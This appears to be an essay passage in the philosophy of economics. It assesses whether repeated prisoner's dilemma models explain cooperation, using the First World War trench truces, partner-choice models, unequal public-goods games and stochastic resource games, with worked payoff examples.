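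In the trenches, the cost c of cooperating is the military advantage a unit loses by holding fire, minus the danger it avoids. If the danger is greater than the advantage, c is negative and holding fire is the dominant choice even in a single encounter. Axelrod argues in one paragraph that c was positive, without estimating either quantity. He also treats the battalion as a single player. But the man who fired took most of the risk, while a weakened enemy would benefit the whole battalion in a later battle, so individual soldiers had less reason to shoot than their battalion did.

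The raids cannot settle this disagreement, because both accounts predict that truces would end once headquarters could force men to attack. The snipers' displays are better evidence for Axelrod, since advertising the ability to retaliate had little point unless the threat helped keep the other side quiet. Firing was also dangerous partly because the enemy would fire back. If a round of the game lasts only as long as one shot, that return fire belongs to the next round and counts as reciprocity. Reciprocity probably contributed to the truces, but the evidence does not establish that it had to overcome a temptation to shoot.

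### What the history explains without the model

In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) accept that many details of the First World War trench truces are consistent with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They consider this much too weak a test, because the same details are consistent with the law of gravity. To explain the truces, the model would have to predict what happened and show what made the difference between a truce and a battle.

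Tit-for-tat often fails to match how the soldiers behaved. Soldiers commonly retaliated three times over, whereas tit-for-tat retaliates once. Breaches of the truce were frequent, but two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes never defect. The enemy's guns were hard to reach, so infantrymen reduced shelling by having their own gunners shell the enemy infantry, who then pressed their artillery to stop.

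Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and most of the front had none even before raids became common. This is the most serious problem for the model, because repetition cannot explain why one sector was quiet and another was not. The folk theorem allows both truce and fighting between equally patient battalions. Ashworth attributed the difference to the attitudes and incentives of elite units, and found that truces arose overwhelmingly between non-elite units. A theorist could represent this by giving elite units a larger c, but the explanation would still come from what Ashworth learned about those units.

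The objection about breaches is less damaging, because later models that allow for mistakes predict occasional defections and favour strategies that recover from them. But Northcott and Alexandrova point out that nobody has applied these models to the trenches. In *How Models Fail*, Arnold (2015) also finds practically no successful empirical application of repeated prisoner's dilemma simulations in more than thirty years.

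Axelrod described two developments in the trenches that his theory did not include. One was ritual, such as a British gun that fired at seven every evening and always hit the same spot. The other was a moral attitude towards the enemy. After a salvo interrupted one truce, a Saxon soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise, and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod suggested that cooperation had changed the payoffs by making the two sides care about each other. If so, repetition may explain how the soldiers came to care, but after that they would not have needed the threat of retaliation to hold their fire.

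### Models as credible worlds

The economist Robert Sugden gave a well-known defence of such models in *Credible Worlds* (2000). He thinks a theoretical model describes an imaginary world, and that economists reason from it to the real world much as they might reason from one city to another. The more credible the imaginary world is, the stronger the inference. Sugden means credible in the way a realistic novel is. Readers know its characters never existed but can believe that such people would act as they do. On this view, we can learn something about real enemies from Axelrod's battalions even if no two real battalions had exactly the payoffs he assumed.

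Researchers can also use a model to find evidence they might otherwise overlook. Axelrod's account implies that truces should have been rarer where units expected to leave soon, unless they could pass the truce on to the units replacing them. A historian could check this in the archives.

Northcott and Alexandrova reply that insight has value only if it leads to explanations or useful ideas, and that here it led to neither. The soldiers already understood reciprocity. One of them wrote a story in which the British need a prisoner or a body to satisfy headquarters, so they offer the Germans money and a stray dog in return for a volunteer. The Germans refuse but hand over a dead comrade on condition that the British bury him decently, and headquarters records a raid that never took place. According to Northcott and Alexandrova, the model even distracts from the most important features of the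 truces, such as how they began.

The soldiers' understanding also partly supports Axelrod, because it is direct evidence that they were reciprocating, which is part of what an actual explanation requires. Northcott and Alexandrova therefore give better reason to think that the formal model added little to Ashworth's history than to doubt that reciprocity mattered. They concede that the prisoner's dilemma has inspired useful work elsewhere, for example on relations between entrepreneurs and investors, but object that nearly 16,000 articles on it since 1960 have yielded few explanations of events outside the laboratory.

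### Partners who can leave

The trenches suit the standard repeated game unusually well in one respect, because a battalion could not choose a different enemy. Customers and friends can leave, and *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) models this by letting players end a relationship after any round and meet someone new who knows nothing about their past.

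Tit-for-tat is then no longer an equilibrium. If everyone cooperates with new partners, a player can defect, leave and do the same to the next partner. With b = 3 and c = 1, he earns 3 points a round, while the others earn at most 2. Relationships therefore have to begin with a period in which nobody helps. Suppose players defect in the first round, cooperate from then on, and leave any partner who defects after the first round. If chance ends a fifth of relationships each round (δ = 0.8), these players average 1.6 points a round. A constant defector exploits each partner at most once, in the second round, and averages 1.33. With these payoffs, the arrangement works if δ is at least one half. If injured players instead stayed and defected for good, a δ of one third would be enough.

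The option to leave makes cooperation harder to sustain in equilibrium, but Graser and colleagues found more of it in their simulations. Averaged over a wide range of benefits and values of δ, cooperation was 42 percent higher when players could leave, though the figure depends on the range they chose. Cooperators stay together, so the people looking for a partner are mostly defectors, who end up meeting each other. Populations also escaped universal defection sooner. Cooperation still broke down occasionally through neutral drift, as it does without the option to leave.

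People seem to adjust their behavior when partners can leave. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, an experiment published in 2022, found that participants reciprocated more and punished less when they thought others had more chances to form new relationships. Participants also preferred to leave partners who punished them. A theory that represents punishment only as defection against a partner who cannot leave would not account for these results.

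### Unequal players

The standard game also gives every player the same costs and benefits. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies public goods games in which players differ in the income they receive each round and in productivity, the factor that multiplies their contributions. Full cooperation can be an equilibrium only if, for every player, δ times what she receives from the others' contributions is at least what she loses by contributing.

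Suppose two players share an income of 100 tokens in a repeated game that multiplies every contribution by 1.6 and divides the result equally. Each token a player contributes returns 0.8 to her and gives 0.8 to the other. If both have 50 tokens, each loses 10 by contributing everything and gains 40 from the other's contribution, so full cooperation requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.25. If one has 75, she loses 15 and gains only 20, which raises the minimum δ to 0.75. If she has more than 80, full cooperation fails however patient the players are, because the poorer player has too little to withhold.

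Hauser and colleagues tested five combinations with 203 pairs of people online. The last column applies their condition to each.

| Treatment | Incomes | Productivities | δ needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal incomes | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 |
| More productive player is richer | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 |
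| More productive player is poorer | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | Impossible |

Some inequality can therefore help when people differ in other ways. In the experiment, pairs earned the most when the more productive player was richer, and cooperation quickly broke down when she was poorer. Part of the difference in earnings arose because full cooperation would earn a surplus of 75 tokens if the more productive player was richer, but only 45 if she was poorer. But pairs in which she was richer also contributed a much larger share of their income. Most of the richer players in these pairs matched the share of income that the poorer player gave, while richer players who were less productive often matched only the number of tokens. Ideas about fairness may therefore have contributed to the result along with the incentives.

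Hauser and colleagues warn that productivity is hard to measure and that rich members may corrupt the institutions that punish free-riders. Their model also takes incomes as given. Power raises the same difficulty, because a player's guaranteed minimum depends on what others can do to her. Suppose a landlord in the donation game can also make his tenant lose 2 points in any round without losing any himself. She helps him in every round and he never helps her, so she loses 1 point a round, for a discounted total of −5 at δ = 0.8. If she refuses once, he inflicts the 2-point loss in every later round, for a total of −8. Complying is her best choice, and his threat is credible because he loses nothing by carrying it out. Repetition makes the arrangement stable, but she has to accept it because of the landlord's power over her.

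### Games that change with play

The standard model repeats the same game in every round, but overfishing this year leaves fewer fish next year. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018), the players' past choices determine which game they play next. In the paper's main example, a player who helps loses 1 point, and the other player gains 2 points if both helped in the previous round but only 1.2 points if either did not.

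Suppose both players use win-stay, lose-shift and do not discount the future. Three rounds of cooperation in the better game earn each of them 3 points. A player who defects once gets 2 points, then 0 while both defect, then 0.2 when they resume cooperation in the worse game, for a total of 2.2. If the benefit were always 2, the third round would bring the defector 1 point instead of 0.2, so he would also earn 3 points and lose nothing by defecting. Hilbe and colleagues found that cooperation evolved when play could move between the two games, although it failed in each game alone.

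The result depends on how the resource responds. Hilbe and colleagues examined all eight ways in which the players' latest choices could determine which of the two games comes next. Cooperation evolved in only two, and in both, mutual cooperation led to the better game and mutual defection to the worse one. In a version with four players, the cooperation rate was 90 percent when the resource deteriorated immediately after a defection, 68 percent when the damage was delayed and 15 percent when there was no damage. A follow-up, *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023), found that knowing the state of the resource is sometimes necessary for cooperation and sometimes reduces it. To apply this model to a fishery, researchers would need to know how quickly the stock recovers and what the fishermen know about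 it.

### Whether the added feature does the explaining

One way to judge these additions is to remove repetition and keep the new feature. If cooperation survives, the feature explains it alone. Fines imposed by an inspector pass this test. The option to leave does not, because people who meet only once have no relationship to end. A changing resource also fails, since Hilbe and colleagues report that single encounters in a changing environment yield much less cooperation than repeated ones. The option to leave and the changing resource therefore make the repeated-game approach more realistic without replacing it.

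Repeated interaction alone may not explain why societies differ. If neighbours within each of two fishing villages deal with each other equally often, but only one village protects its fish stock, the reason may be that fish recover faster in one lagoon than in the other, or that one village has a few very rich boat owners. A defender of repeated games can include any such feature in a larger model, as Binmore does with institutions, but each addition has to be based on evidence about that place.

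Modellers reasonably answer that every model leaves things out and that a model of everything would be no easier to understand than the world. Christian Hilbe told the magazine Nautilus that his group tries to capture the logic of a problem such as climate change in a very simple model, knowing that solving the model does not solve the problem. Simplifying also shows which assumptions matter. For example, modellers had to study a game in which partners cannot leave before they could learn that tit-for-tat depends on this restriction.

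Northcott and Alexandrova agree that an idealised model can explain a result if its false assumptions make no difference to that result. A physicist, for example, can ignore friction for a falling stone but not for a sledge. The assumption that people either help fully or not at all appears to fail this test, since Efferson and colleagues found that repetition alone did not reliably sustain cooperation once players could choose how much to help. Graser and colleagues list further simplifications in their own model, including that each player has one partner at a time and never makes a mistake. Other theorists can relax these one by one, but finding out which of them matter in a particular village also requires fieldwork there.
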